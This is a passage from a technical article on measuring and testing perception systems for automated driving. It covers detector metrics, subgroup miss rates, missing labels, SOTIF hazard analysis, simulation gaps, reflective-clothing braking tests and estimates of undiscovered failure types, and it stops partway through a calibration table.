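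| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

ALFNet's recall is 93% at a confidence threshold of zero and 39% at a higher one. The 93% is of little practical use, because at a threshold of zero the detector keeps every guess, however weak. The same score can also mean different things for different detectors. In *Failing to Learn* (2017), Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for two detectors but 0.98 for a third, Faster R-CNN, because it gave high confidence to many false alarms. An engineer who hears that a detector has 93% recall should ask what threshold the test used and whether the car uses the same one.

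Suppose a test has 950 labelled pedestrians, and the detector produces 960 boxes above a fixed threshold, 930 of which match a label. Recall is then 930 out of 950, or 97.9%, and precision is 930 out of 960, or 96.9%.

The team then repeats the calculation for each slice, which requires labels for whatever defines the slice. None of the datasets Li and colleagues used recorded pedestrians' ages, so two annotators independently marked each person as a child or an adult, and a third person settled disagreements. Khoshkdahan and colleagues avoided most of this work because their dataset already marked 17 points on each body, such as knees and ankles. A program used these points to work out whether a pedestrian's legs were apart and an elbow was bent.

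### Average precision and what a planner needs

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision, which combines the results at every confidence threshold into one number. Suppose an image contains four pedestrians and a detector returns five boxes. From most to least confident, they are a hit, a hit, a false alarm, a hit and a false alarm. Precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, is 100% at the first two hits and 75% at the third. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, who counts as zero, so the average over the four pedestrians is 69%. This is the area under a curve of precision against recall, although benchmarks differ in how they draw the curve.

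A second detector returns eight boxes for the same image, with hits ranked first, third, fifth and eighth. Its average precision is also 0.69, but it finds all four pedestrians, with four false alarms. A car runs its detector at one threshold, and its planner needs the number of pedestrians missed at that threshold, which average precision doesn't provide.

It also gives every object the same weight. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead. The paper proposes scoring each miss by the hardest braking it would require. For a stationary object, this is v²/(2(R − vt)), where v is the car's speed, R is the distance to the object and t is the car's reaction time,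 which the paper sets at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a stationary car in the same lane requires braking of 2.1 metres per second squared from 50 metres away. From 10 metres it requires 16.5, well above the paper's physical limit of 10, so the car could not stop in time.

When Kaul and colleagues applied this and two related measures to errors on two driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the level they had chosen as critical. In one of the errors that reached that level, a detector failed for about 16 seconds to find a car almost directly ahead. The dataset has ten labelled frames a second, so this would add about 160 misses to an ordinary recall calculation, the same as if the detector had missed 160 different parked cars for one frame each. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their measures to pick out errors worth investigating, but say the measures can't replace tests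 in which the car reacts to what it detects.

Overlap similarly ignores which side of an object an error is on. A box that stops 30 centimetres short of a car's rear bumper can overlap the label exactly as much as one that stops short of the front bumper, but only the error at the rear matters to someone driving up behind. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) makes this general criticism of standard measures and proposes one based on how completely the box covers the object as seen from the car carrying the detector. *EPSM* (2025) criticises average precision for also ignoring an object's speed and type.

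Despite these criticisms, average precision was closely correlated with driving performance in the best direct test. Schreier and colleagues put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car and compared each detector's offline scores with how the car drove. Average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions (ignoring the sign) and 0.81 with an overall driving score. The nuScenes score, which adds errors in position, size, heading and speed, did slightly better, at 0.91 and 0.85. Giving nearby objects more weight raised average precision's correlation with collisions to 0.96. Measures based on how detection errors changed the planned route sound more relevant to driving, but had correlations of only 0.65 to 0.78.

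All 16 detectors were tested with the same planner, and half were versions of the other half trained for 36 hours instead of 72. Detectors are probably easier to rank correctly when some are only partly trained. Still, a team choosing between two detectors can reasonably start with average precision. It can't use average precision to set a top speed, because the better detector may still detect pedestrians too late. To set a top speed, Milojevic and colleagues model the rates of misses and false alarms separately for different distances, object properties, sensors and environmental conditions. Their planner can rely on a detection only where both rates are below a set limit.

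### Averages hide weak slices

Suppose 1% of the pedestrians in a test set use wheelchairs, and a detector finds 50% of them and 98.5% of everyone else. Overall recall is 98.0%, half a point lower than it would be if the detector found wheelchair users as often as everyone else. Among 100,000 pedestrians, it misses 500 of the 1,000 wheelchair users and 1,485 of the 99,000 others, so 1% of the people account for about a quarter of the misses. Now suppose that retraining lowers recall to 10% for wheelchair users and raises it to 99% for everyone else. Overall recall rises to 98.1%, so the new version looks like an improvement.

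Li and colleagues, for example, had 19,524 adults and only 591 children in their data. Averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rate was 23.8% for adults and 43.9% for children. Because there were so few children, the combined rate works out at 24.3%, and the gap is not visible from that figure alone. The gap appeared in all eight detectors and was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

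The published results also separate day from night:

| Detector | Adults, day | Adults, night | Children, day | Children, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5% | 6.8% | 25.6% | 33.8% |
| YOLOX | 10.8% | 17.8% | 40.8% | 54.9% |
| MGAN | 27.9% | 49.7% | 43.5% | 69.0% |
| PRNet | 34.8% | 72.6% | 56.9% | 93.0% |
| Average of all eight | 18.8% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 63.2% |

In darkness, PRNet's miss rate for adults rose by 38 percentage points and Cascade R-CNN's by about two, so a general belief such as "detectors miss twice as many people at night" could be badly wrong for a particular detector. A more accurate detector also doesn't necessarily perform more equally across groups. Cascade R-CNN was among the most accurate, but it missed children about five times as often as adults. PRNet, which was much worse for both groups, missed children less than twice as often as adults by day.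 These detectors are published research models, some of them old, and the percentages don't describe any car on the road.

Miss rates can differ between groups only in some conditions. By day, the detectors missed 17.2% of men and 17.3% of women. At night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Over all images, the gap was 1.2 points and not significant.

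The findings on skin tone are less consistent. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, reported that detectors performed worse on darker-skinned pedestrians in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and that neither time of day nor obstruction explained the gap. The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues, which used the same dataset for skin tone, reported an average miss rate 7.5 percentage points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians. In the revised version, called *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average miss rate is 29.7% for dark-skinned and 30.2% for light-skinned pedestrians, which is not a significant difference. Three detectors did show a significant gap, but they missed light-skinned people more often. Both versions list the same number of pedestrians in each group, so the change presumably came from how the researchers ran or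 scored the detectors. Someone who read only the first version would still believe that the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often on average, which the revised figures contradict.

More recently, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors were more likely to miss pedestrians whose legs were together, whose elbows were straight or who were facing sideways. A person crossing in front of a car is usually sideways to it, so missing sideways pedestrians affects the people the car is most likely to hit. Hidden legs also reduced detection more than a hidden head or upper body, which matters because parked cars often hide the legs of someone about to step into the road.

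Engineers can't tell from a low figure for a slice what caused it. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they look small in the image, which makes them hard to detect. If that is the whole explanation, a child and an adult of the same height in pixels should be equally easy to detect, and engineers could deal with the problem by slowing the car so that it detects children at closer range. If the detector is also worse at recognizing children than adults of the same pixel height, slowing the car may not be enough. Engineers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing detection of children and adults at equal pixel heights.

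Weather slices have the same problem. Suppose a lidar detector finds 98% of cars within 30 metres and 80% of those farther away, whether or not it is snowing. If half the cars in the snowy recordings are beyond 30 metres, compared with a fifth in the clear recordings, recall is 89% in snow and 94% in clear weather, even though snow has no effect. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) found evidence of this problem in WADS-3D, a winter driving dataset. For all five detectors in the study, recall depended mainly on an object's distance and the number of lidar points on it, and less on noise from the weather. But snow can itself reduce the number of points on an object, so some of the apparent effect of having few points may be an effect of snow.

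### Objects missing from the labels

In the example with 950 labelled pedestrians, the detector found 930, a recall of 97.9%. Suppose the labellers overlooked another 50 pedestrians in the recordings, and the detector found only 10 of them. It then found 940 of 1,000 pedestrians, so its true recall is 94%. It missed 60, three times as many as the test showed. The 10 unlabelled pedestrians it found were also counted as false alarms, so the measured precision is lower than the true precision.

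Missing labels make measured recall too high because annotators and detectors tend to overlook the same pedestrians, such as those who are far away, in shadow or half behind a van. If detectors found unlabelled pedestrians as often as labelled ones, measured recall would still be accurate.

Driving datasets have missing labels. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) examines a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft and an internal one from a car research organization, both labelled by leading commercial vendors. The researchers found errors in 32 of the 46 Lyft validation scenes, and some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving and within 20 metres of the recording car. They also checked all of one 15-second scene from the internal data and found 24 objects that had no label at any point. They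 believe this scene is representative, but a single scene can't establish the usual rate.

They built a tool called Fixy to find such errors without checking everything by hand. It runs a lidar detector over the recordings, joins the boxes into tracks and discards every track that has a human label. It then compares the size and speed of the remaining tracks with those of objects that people have already labelled, and ranks the most typical highest. A box the size of a truck that moves smoothly at a normal speed for several seconds, but has no label, is probably a truck that the labellers missed. A human auditor then looks at the highest-ranked tracks. In the Lyft scenes with errors, 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were real missing objects, compared with 32% to 39% for simpler hand-written rules.

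In the exhaustively checked scene, Fixy found 18 of the 24 missing objects. It also found a motorcycle that the vendor and the company's auditors had missed. The motorcycle was close to the car, but other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second.

But a tool that starts from a detector's output can suggest only objects that the detector found. If a company used the detector under test to look for missing labels in the example above, it could recover at most the 10 unlabelled pedestrians that the detector had found. Measured recall would then be 940 out of 960, which is still 97.9%. The other 40 people, whom both the labellers and the detector missed, would still be missing from the labels. A different detector or sensor could find some of them, and so could people who watch the whole recording with no boxes on the screen.

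Ramanagopal and colleagues look for misses without labels by using inconsistencies in the detector's output. If it detects a car in one frame but not the next, a tracker estimates where the car should be, and a classifier predicts whether the gap is a real miss. They also compare detections between the left and right images of a stereo camera. These methods can reveal intermittent misses, but not an object that the detector misses in every frame from both cameras.

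### How many encounters a slice needs

A detector that misses nobody in 300 encounters could still have a true miss rate of about 1%. If the miss rate were exactly 1% and the encounters were independent, the chance of detecting all 300 people would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. Higher miss rates would make this even less likely, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after a test with no misses is roughly three divided by the number of encounters.

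To support the claim that a car detects a walking adult at 60 metres, at night in rain, in 99 of 100 encounters, a team thus needs about 300 such encounters without a miss. With one miss, it needs about 475 encounters, and with two, about 630. To support 99.9% instead of 99%, it would need about 3,000 encounters without a miss. These figures are for a single slice. Three kinds of pedestrian, four distances and five combinations of light and weather make 60 slices, which would need 18,000 encounters at 300 each.

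Test data rarely come close to this. In the study by Li and colleagues, the published percentages correspond to only 71 children at night. Cascade R-CNN missed 24 of them (33.8%), so the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 24% to 45%. By day it missed 25.6% of 520 children. With so few children at night, the difference could easily be chance, even though it looks large in the table. The finding that this detector misses children more often than adults is much more secure, because that gap is so wide.

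Counting images instead of encounters can overstate how much evidence a test provides. At ten frames a second, 300 images might show a single pedestrian for half a minute, and a perfect score would be evidence only about detecting that person, in that coat, on that street.

When a team measures recall on many small slices, some may look weak by chance. Suppose true recall is 95% in each of 60 slices, and each slice contains 40 encounters. There is a 57% chance that at least one slice will show a recall of 85% or less. A team that works on the worst slice may be trying to fix a weakness that doesn't exist, and when the next test gives a better result, the team will believe its fix worked. To avoid this, the team should test the suspicious slice again on new recordings before changing anything.

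### The Air Force targeting experiment

Even a large, well-labelled test supports a belief only for the conditions in its recordings. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (also covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest, December 2021) reports a description by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, of a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was now accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". He was more worried that it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and he blamed the training data.

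The 90% was the program's own confidence, and nobody has published what its engineers expected, though people often cite the two figures as though the Air Force had expected 90% and got 25%. Simpson said that the program performed well under the original conditions but gave no accuracy figure for them. The article doesn't give the number of images or explain what counted as accurate, so the 25% could refer to recall, precision or something else. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the effect of each is unknown. Military Times has since written that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although the original article describes only a test with data from another sensor.

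The case is therefore weak evidence about how wrong engineers tend to be, but it shows why they shouldn't substitute a detector's confidence for measured accuracy in new conditions. They can check the confidence by labelling a sample of data from the new sensor and counting how many of the boxes with a score near 0.9 are correct. If the program behaves as Simpson described, the fraction will be closer to one in four than to nine in ten, and 100 such boxes would be enough to show the difference.

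## Searching for failures nobody has listed

A test on labelled recordings covers only the conditions in those recordings, so engineers also have to search for conditions missing from their list and estimate how much they have missed.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The car industry's standard for this search is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them is broken. For example, a detector may miss a person in a dark coat while running exactly as its engineers built it. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error.

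ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It can be in the specification, for example if the requirements cover only upright pedestrians, or in performance, for example if the detector misses people it was meant to detect. The weakness becomes dangerous when a triggering condition, such as an unlit road, activates it.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For an imaginary car, the four areas might contain these examples:

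| | Car responds safely | Car responds dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the scenario | Adult crossing in daylight | Adult in a dark coat crossing an unlit road |
| Engineers don't know the scenario | Person carrying a mattress | Person wearing reflective strips |

The aim is to reduce the number of scenarios that are both unknown and dangerous. *What is SOTIF*, an introduction by Ansys, which sells simulation software, gives priority to discovering these scenarios. Once a scenario is known, engineers can change the system or restrict where and when it operates, then test the scenario again.

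According to *EVOLVING LANDSCAPES OF COLLABORATIVE TESTING FOR ADAS & AD*, a report from the industry standards body ASAM, a company that wants to release a car has to prove that the car is safe in known scenarios and sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown, unsafe one. Engineers can test known scenarios one at a time, but they can only estimate the risk from unknown ones. How they classify scenarios also depends on their beliefs, so if they wrongly judge a known scenario safe, they may never test it properly.

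### One analysis: a pedestrian at dusk

Suppose a driver-assistance system uses a camera and radar to brake for pedestrians at up to 50 km/h. To prevent false braking, the engineers designed it to brake only if both sensors report a person. They now ask what could go wrong just after sunset.

The sky is still bright, but the road is nearly dark and the street lamps are off. The camera sets its exposure for the whole picture, so a person in a dark coat almost disappears against the road. This scene is the triggering condition. The insufficiency is that the detector needs more contrast than the image provides, perhaps because its training data contain few people at dusk. The camera therefore reports the pedestrian late, which ISO calls an output insufficiency because the problem is still confined to one part of the system. The late report leads to hazardous behaviour by the whole car only because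 the braking rule excludes people detected by radar alone.

The engineers then work out how close the car can get to the pedestrian before detection comes too late. At 50 km/h, if the brakes take half a second to act and then slow the car at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 23 metres to stop. If the camera detects the dark coat at 45 metres by day, the car has plenty of room to stop. If it detects the coat at only 18 metres at dusk, the car hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h.

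A driver might still prevent the crash. In ISO's example, a monitoring camera should detect an inattentive driver, so harm requires a second triggering condition that makes the camera fail. The two failures may not be independent, however. If the monitoring camera also works badly in low light, dusk could cause both failures.

They could collect more training data at dusk, let the radar start gentle braking by itself, or limit the speed. A car that detects the pedestrian at 18 metres can stop in time from at most 43 km/h, so a limit of 40 km/h at dusk would leave a small margin. All of this depends on the figure of 18 metres, which is a guess until somebody measures it. Because of the analysis, the test team now has a new slice to record.

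### What different search methods can and cannot find

Analyses like this one start with experts and checklists. Adee notes in a thesis on highly automated driving that ISO 21448 refers to traditional methods such as failure mode and effects analysis and fault trees. The first works forward from a weakness in one part to its consequences, and the second works backward from an accident to its possible causes. Experts can do this before any software exists, and they are good at predicting the effects of basic physics, such as low contrast at dusk. But they can't list failures they can't imagine, and they may misjudge the ones they do list. For example, most people would expect reflective clothing to make a pedestrian easier to detect, which isn't always right.

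Altering images is a quick way to test such ideas. A program takes a photograph in which the detector finds a pedestrian, darkens or blurs it, and runs the detector again. The pedestrian hasn't moved, so the old label is still correct. Because only one thing has changed, engineers can separate the effect of darkness from that of distance, which they often can't do with subsets of ordinary recordings. But they will find only weaknesses related to the alterations they have programmed. A darkened daytime photograph also lacks the headlights, shadows and sensor noise of a real night, so a detector may fail on the altered image and succeed at night, or the reverse.

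In simulation, engineers can combine conditions, stage dangerous encounters and let the car react. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of rare, high-risk situations. Those that try to identify such situations usually combine a simulator with a search algorithm. The algorithm might run a scenario, measure how close the car came to a crash, and adjust a pedestrian's speed or starting point to bring the next run closer. This can uncover combinations that no expert would have tried, but not problems with objects or materials that the simulator doesn't contain.

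Closed-track tests use real sensors, light and materials, with a mannequin in place of a person. A team can confirm a suspected cause by changing one thing at a time. Each run takes time and equipment, so the team can try only a few dozen conditions, which it has to choose in advance.

Fleet recordings can contain objects that nobody thought of. People can't watch all the recordings, so programs search them for detections that disagree between sensors or over time. If the lidar shows something the size of a person and the camera detector finds nothing, a reviewer looks at the clip. Once the car has detected a pedestrian at 15 metres, a program can also trace the lidar points back to 60 metres and count the frames in which the detector missed that person. Ramanagopal and colleagues used similar checks, looking for gaps in tracks and comparing pairs of stereo images. These comparisons can't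 reveal an object that every sensor misses throughout, and the recordings cover only roads the fleet has driven.

These methods are more useful together. A recording may show that the system missed a worker in a reflective vest, but not whether the vest, the worker's posture or the light caused the miss. A track test can separate those explanations, but nobody would have known to run it without the recording.

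### Late detection of stop signs

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, searched for conditions in which a car would recognize a stop sign too late. They drove a car towards the sign at 30 mph in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and ran five detectors on the camera images. All five were trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, so the results don't describe any carmaker's system.

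At each distance, the researchers averaged the five confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. A stop counted as safe only if the average reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and didn't drop below 0.75 after that. They used the standard deviation of the scores to measure how much the detectors disagreed.

The first set of tests had 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Ten levels of each weather setting would have required 400,000 scenarios, so the researchers recommend random sampling or a guided search for future work. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more obstructions, including trees, graffiti and signs with altered colours. Among the weather settings, fog and sun height had the largest effects.

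Failures also occurred in clear weather. When a parked ambulance partly blocked the sign in clear conditions, average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and did not pass 0.75 until the car was within 13.55 metres. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car got closer, and passed 0.75 at about 12.5 metres. In bright daylight, average confidence in a sign with altered colour and texture fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached from 34.55 to 31.55 metres.

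The paper describes eight failures in detail but reports only that a "significant portion" of all scenarios went well. It therefore identifies conditions worth testing without showing how often they cause failures. The researchers also judged rainy scenarios by the dry stopping distance. Their formula gives a stopping distance of 50.72 metres at 30 mph on wet asphalt, so a scenario could pass their test even though a real car could not stop in time.

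In the road trials, a person drove a test car towards a stop sign partly hidden by someone standing in front of it. On the 10 mph approach, average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres and stayed high until about 12 metres. At around 10 metres it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, then recovered at about 7 metres, just before the 6-metre stopping distance. The researchers warn that such a drop could cause a car to stop braking partway through.

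On the 25 mph approach described earlier, all five detectors missed the sign at the 19-metre stopping distance, and average confidence passed 0.75 only just before 13 metres. If the car started reacting then, with the one-second reaction time used for these stopping distances, and braked as hard as a dry road allows, it would reach the sign at about 22 mph.

The paper reports only one approach at each speed, and the driver slowed to about 5 mph during the first, so the trials can't show that speed caused the difference. They do illustrate a limit of searching for disagreement. Such a search would have flagged the 10 mph clip for review, because the detectors disagreed sharply during the sudden drop, but it would have missed the more dangerous failure at 25 mph, when the detectors agreed.

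### When simulation gives the wrong answer

The NIST researchers' road trials were too few to establish that the simulated results reflect real behaviour, although the researchers take them as confirmation. A more direct comparison gives reason for doubt. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built a digital copy of a small robotic car and its indoor track, then ran the same courses in simulation and on the real track.

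The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other used a short-range depth sensor, which they call lidar, and grouped its points into obstacles by fixed rules instead of learned ones. On the harder course, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just beyond it. They also tested the camera system in a second room that was not in its training data.

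The researchers added two intermediate tests. In one, the real car moved around the track but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, it received real sensor data with simulated objects inserted. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

| Test | Camera system, hard course | Lidar system, hard course | Camera system, new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
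| Real car, simulated sensor data | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 | Not tested |
| Real car, simulated objects in real sensor data | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Real car, real surroundings | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

In simulation, the camera system failed on a course that the real car completed every time, and succeeded in a room where the real car always failed. None of the lidar system's failures appeared in simulation.

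Differences in sensor data explain much of this. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated camera images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, while real images with simulated objects scored 0.93. Simulated lidar points were off by 10 centimetres on average and about a metre at worst. Even the average error mattered because the obstacles were only 0.4 to 1.6 metres from the sensor, though it would matter little to a full-sized car. Simulated steering and speed were also inaccurate. However, when the researchers gave the lidar system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, so its failures had come from perception.

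Engineers should check simulated failures with real sensors before trying to fix them. Otherwise a team might spend months correcting a weakness that exists only in the simulator. Failures that simulation misses are harder to catch, because nobody has a reason to recheck a simulated success. A company that replays only its simulated failures on a track will never find them, so it should also replay a random sample of the successes.

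The numbers won't carry over to full-sized cars because the track was simple, the simulator wasn't photorealistic and there were few runs. If the lidar system had been equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, all four of its failures would still have occurred in the real runs about 4% of the time. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems, though of a different size, with industrial simulators and full-sized vehicles. Inserting simulated objects into real sensor data gave much better results, but this method depends on how well somebody has modelled the object. If the model doesn't reproduce how reflective tape shines in headlights, the method won't reveal a problem with reflective tape either.

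### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found such a problem on a test track. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult mannequin crossing the road at night from either side.

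They dressed the mannequin in white clothes, plain black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. They tested each outfit with low beams and three levels of lighting at the crossing: none, 10 lux and the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. They also tested plain black clothes with high beams and no other lighting. They ran up to three trials of each combination, stopping early when a car responded consistently.

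Over 167 trials, the Honda hit the mannequin 84% of the time, the Mazda 88% and the Subaru 2%. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows how much the Honda and the Mazda, using low beams, slowed on average before reaching the mannequin.

| Car and lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
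|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The clearest evidence is that under 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a mannequin in plain black clothes but not at all when the same clothes had strips. The jacket helped the Mazda in weak light but kept the Honda from responding even under 20 lux. The Subaru stopped in every trial except one, in which the mannequin wore strips under 10 lux, so the problem is not inherent to automatic braking.

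Strips on the wrists, knees and ankles help human drivers because people recognize the pattern of a walking body from a few moving points. A detector can do this only if it gained the ability in training. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered bright, separate pieces on a dark background instead of a complete human shape. One way to test this would be to put the strips on white clothes, which would leave the outline of the body visible. If the cars then braked, the broken outline would be the more likely cause of the earlier failures.

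Kidd and Spivey left open whether real workwear, which has reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric, would cause the same problem. The American Automobile Association tested this in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). At night, a 2024 Honda Accord braked for a mannequin in ordinary clothes in three of five runs and avoided it in two. When the mannequin wore fluorescent workwear with reflective material, the Accord hit it at full speed in all five runs. By day, the Accord avoided the mannequin every time in either outfit. A 2025 Toyota Camry avoided it in all conditions, and a 2025 Chevrolet Malibu did better at night with the workwear, avoiding three collisions instead of one. With five runs per condition, the Accord's result could be partly luck, but it agrees with what IIHS found for the CR-V.

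Neither organization could see the cars' lists of detected objects, so a failure to brake is not necessarily a missed detection. In AAA's daytime tests with ordinary clothes, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 warned the driver in all five runs but never applied automatic emergency braking, so it had evidently detected something. The carmakers' engineers could check the internal data to see whether the Honda and Mazda systems missed the mannequin or detected it but did not brake.

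The standard test would not have revealed the problem. The CR-V had earned IIHS's "advanced" rating for night-time pedestrian braking, in a test where the mannequins wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey worry that such fixed requirements encourage carmakers to build systems that work for the mannequin but fail for people who look different, so they recommend that testing organizations vary the clothing.

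### Estimating what remains unfound

Reflective strips are one triggering condition that was discovered because somebody decided to test them. A company can estimate how often it will encounter conditions it hasn't yet found, though it can't count how many remain. The estimation method is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

Suppose a team has collected 200 missed detections and sorted them by type, such as "person sitting on the kerb" or "cyclist behind a bus shelter", and 30 of the types have turned up exactly once. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next miss will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by the total number of misses. Here that is 30/200, or 15%.

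The team can see why by removing one of the 200 misses at random and checking whether the other 199 include its type. For 30 of the 200, they don't, because the removed miss was the only example of its type. The removed miss stands in for the next miss, which the team hasn't seen yet.

The estimate has sampling error. If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 23%. The team can also convert the percentage into a rate per encounter. If the 200 misses came from 20,000 encounters, the car misses something in 1% of encounters and something of a new type in about 0.15%, or one in 670. This rate is more useful for a release decision than the 15% alone, although it doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be.

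The calculation assumes that the 200 misses are independent and come from the same mix of situations as the next one. Suppose 100 of them are the same parked trailer, which the car passes every day. If the team counts the trailer once, it has 101 misses, 31 of which are the only example of their type, and the estimate doubles to 31%. The misses should come from a random sample of ordinary driving, not from simulation or track tests, because engineers chose those situations.

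The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides its types. If it merged "person sitting on the kerb" and "person kneeling by a car" into "person not standing", and merged other types in the same way, only six types might be left with a single example. The estimate would then fall to 3% even though the car had not changed. The team should decide on its types before it counts. The 200 also exclude objects that both the detector and the labellers overlook, so the estimate does not account for them.

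The estimate assumes that the next miss will come from the same mix of types as the earlier ones, and this assumption fails when the software changes. Retraining may remove some types of miss and create others, so a list from the old version is a poor guide to the new one. The team can run the new version on the same random sample of recordings, sort its misses by type and recalculate the estimate.

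Recordings from old routes can't show how often new types of misses will occur on new routes. Suppose the company expands to a second city, where half of all misses involve things the first city didn't have, such as trams and their passengers. Even if the other half follow the old pattern, the chance that the next miss is of a new type rises from 15% to about 58%. The team would need a new sample from the second city to make a useful estimate there.

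## Checking whether the system notices when it cannot see

Engineers will never find every weakness in a perception system, and some weaknesses can't be fixed. Training can't enable a camera to see a pedestrian through thick fog, for example. A car can still drive safely in fog if it recognizes that its view has shortened and either slows down or warns the driver early enough. Engineers have to test this ability to recognize degraded visibility separately from the object detector.

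### Why an early warning matters

Suppose a car enters a cloud of dust at 90 km/h, and the dust hides a lorry stopped 120 metres ahead. The monitor, the program that checks for impaired perception, takes one second to detect the dust and another half second to sound an alert. The driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the alert and brake. By then the car has travelled 100 metres. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it hits the lorry at about 71 km/h.

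Now suppose the car also starts slowing at 3 metres per second squared as soon as the monitor recognizes the dust. It has slowed to 58 km/h by the time the driver brakes, and it stops 12 metres before the lorry. Recognizing the dust therefore helps little unless it happens early and the car acts on it. But another driver may hit the slowing car from behind, so engineers can't make the car slow at the slightest doubt.

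### How degradation detection works

The simplest monitors check the sensor. A program can measure how sharp the camera image is, how many pixels have reached their maximum brightness, or how many lidar pulses come back from the road surface. Mud on a lens is easy to recognize because it blurs the same patch in every frame. Fog is harder to recognize, since a smooth grey image might show fog or the back of a grey lorry. To help tell them apart, a monitor can track how far ahead the detector finds lane markings. If it normally finds them out to 80 metres and now finds none beyond 30, either visibility has dropped or the paint has worn away.

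Other monitors compare the outputs of different sensors. If the radar reports a large object ahead and the camera detector reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down while it collects more data. The comparison helps most when the sensors have different weaknesses. Radar waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light does, but two cameras facing the same way may both fail when pointed at the sun.

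A monitor can also use the detector's confidence scores, which often fall as the image gets worse, but a pedestrian completely hidden by fog produces no score.

Detectors of unfamiliar input compare each image, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data. The SMIRK braking demonstrator has one. The weakness of these detectors is that a scene's unfamiliarity doesn't reliably indicate how difficult it is. A carnival float may look like nothing in the training data and still be easy to detect, while fog can hide a pedestrian even if the training data contain thousands of foggy images.

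### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, 90% of the boxes it scores at 0.9 should contain a real object. Engineers check this by grouping boxes with similar scores and counting the correct ones. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 boxes from clear air and 1,000 from fog.

| Confidence score | Boxes in clear air | Correct | Boxes in fog | Correct |
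|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 (90%) | 300 | 210 (70%) |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 (70%) | 300 | 165 (55%) |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 400 | 180 (45%) |

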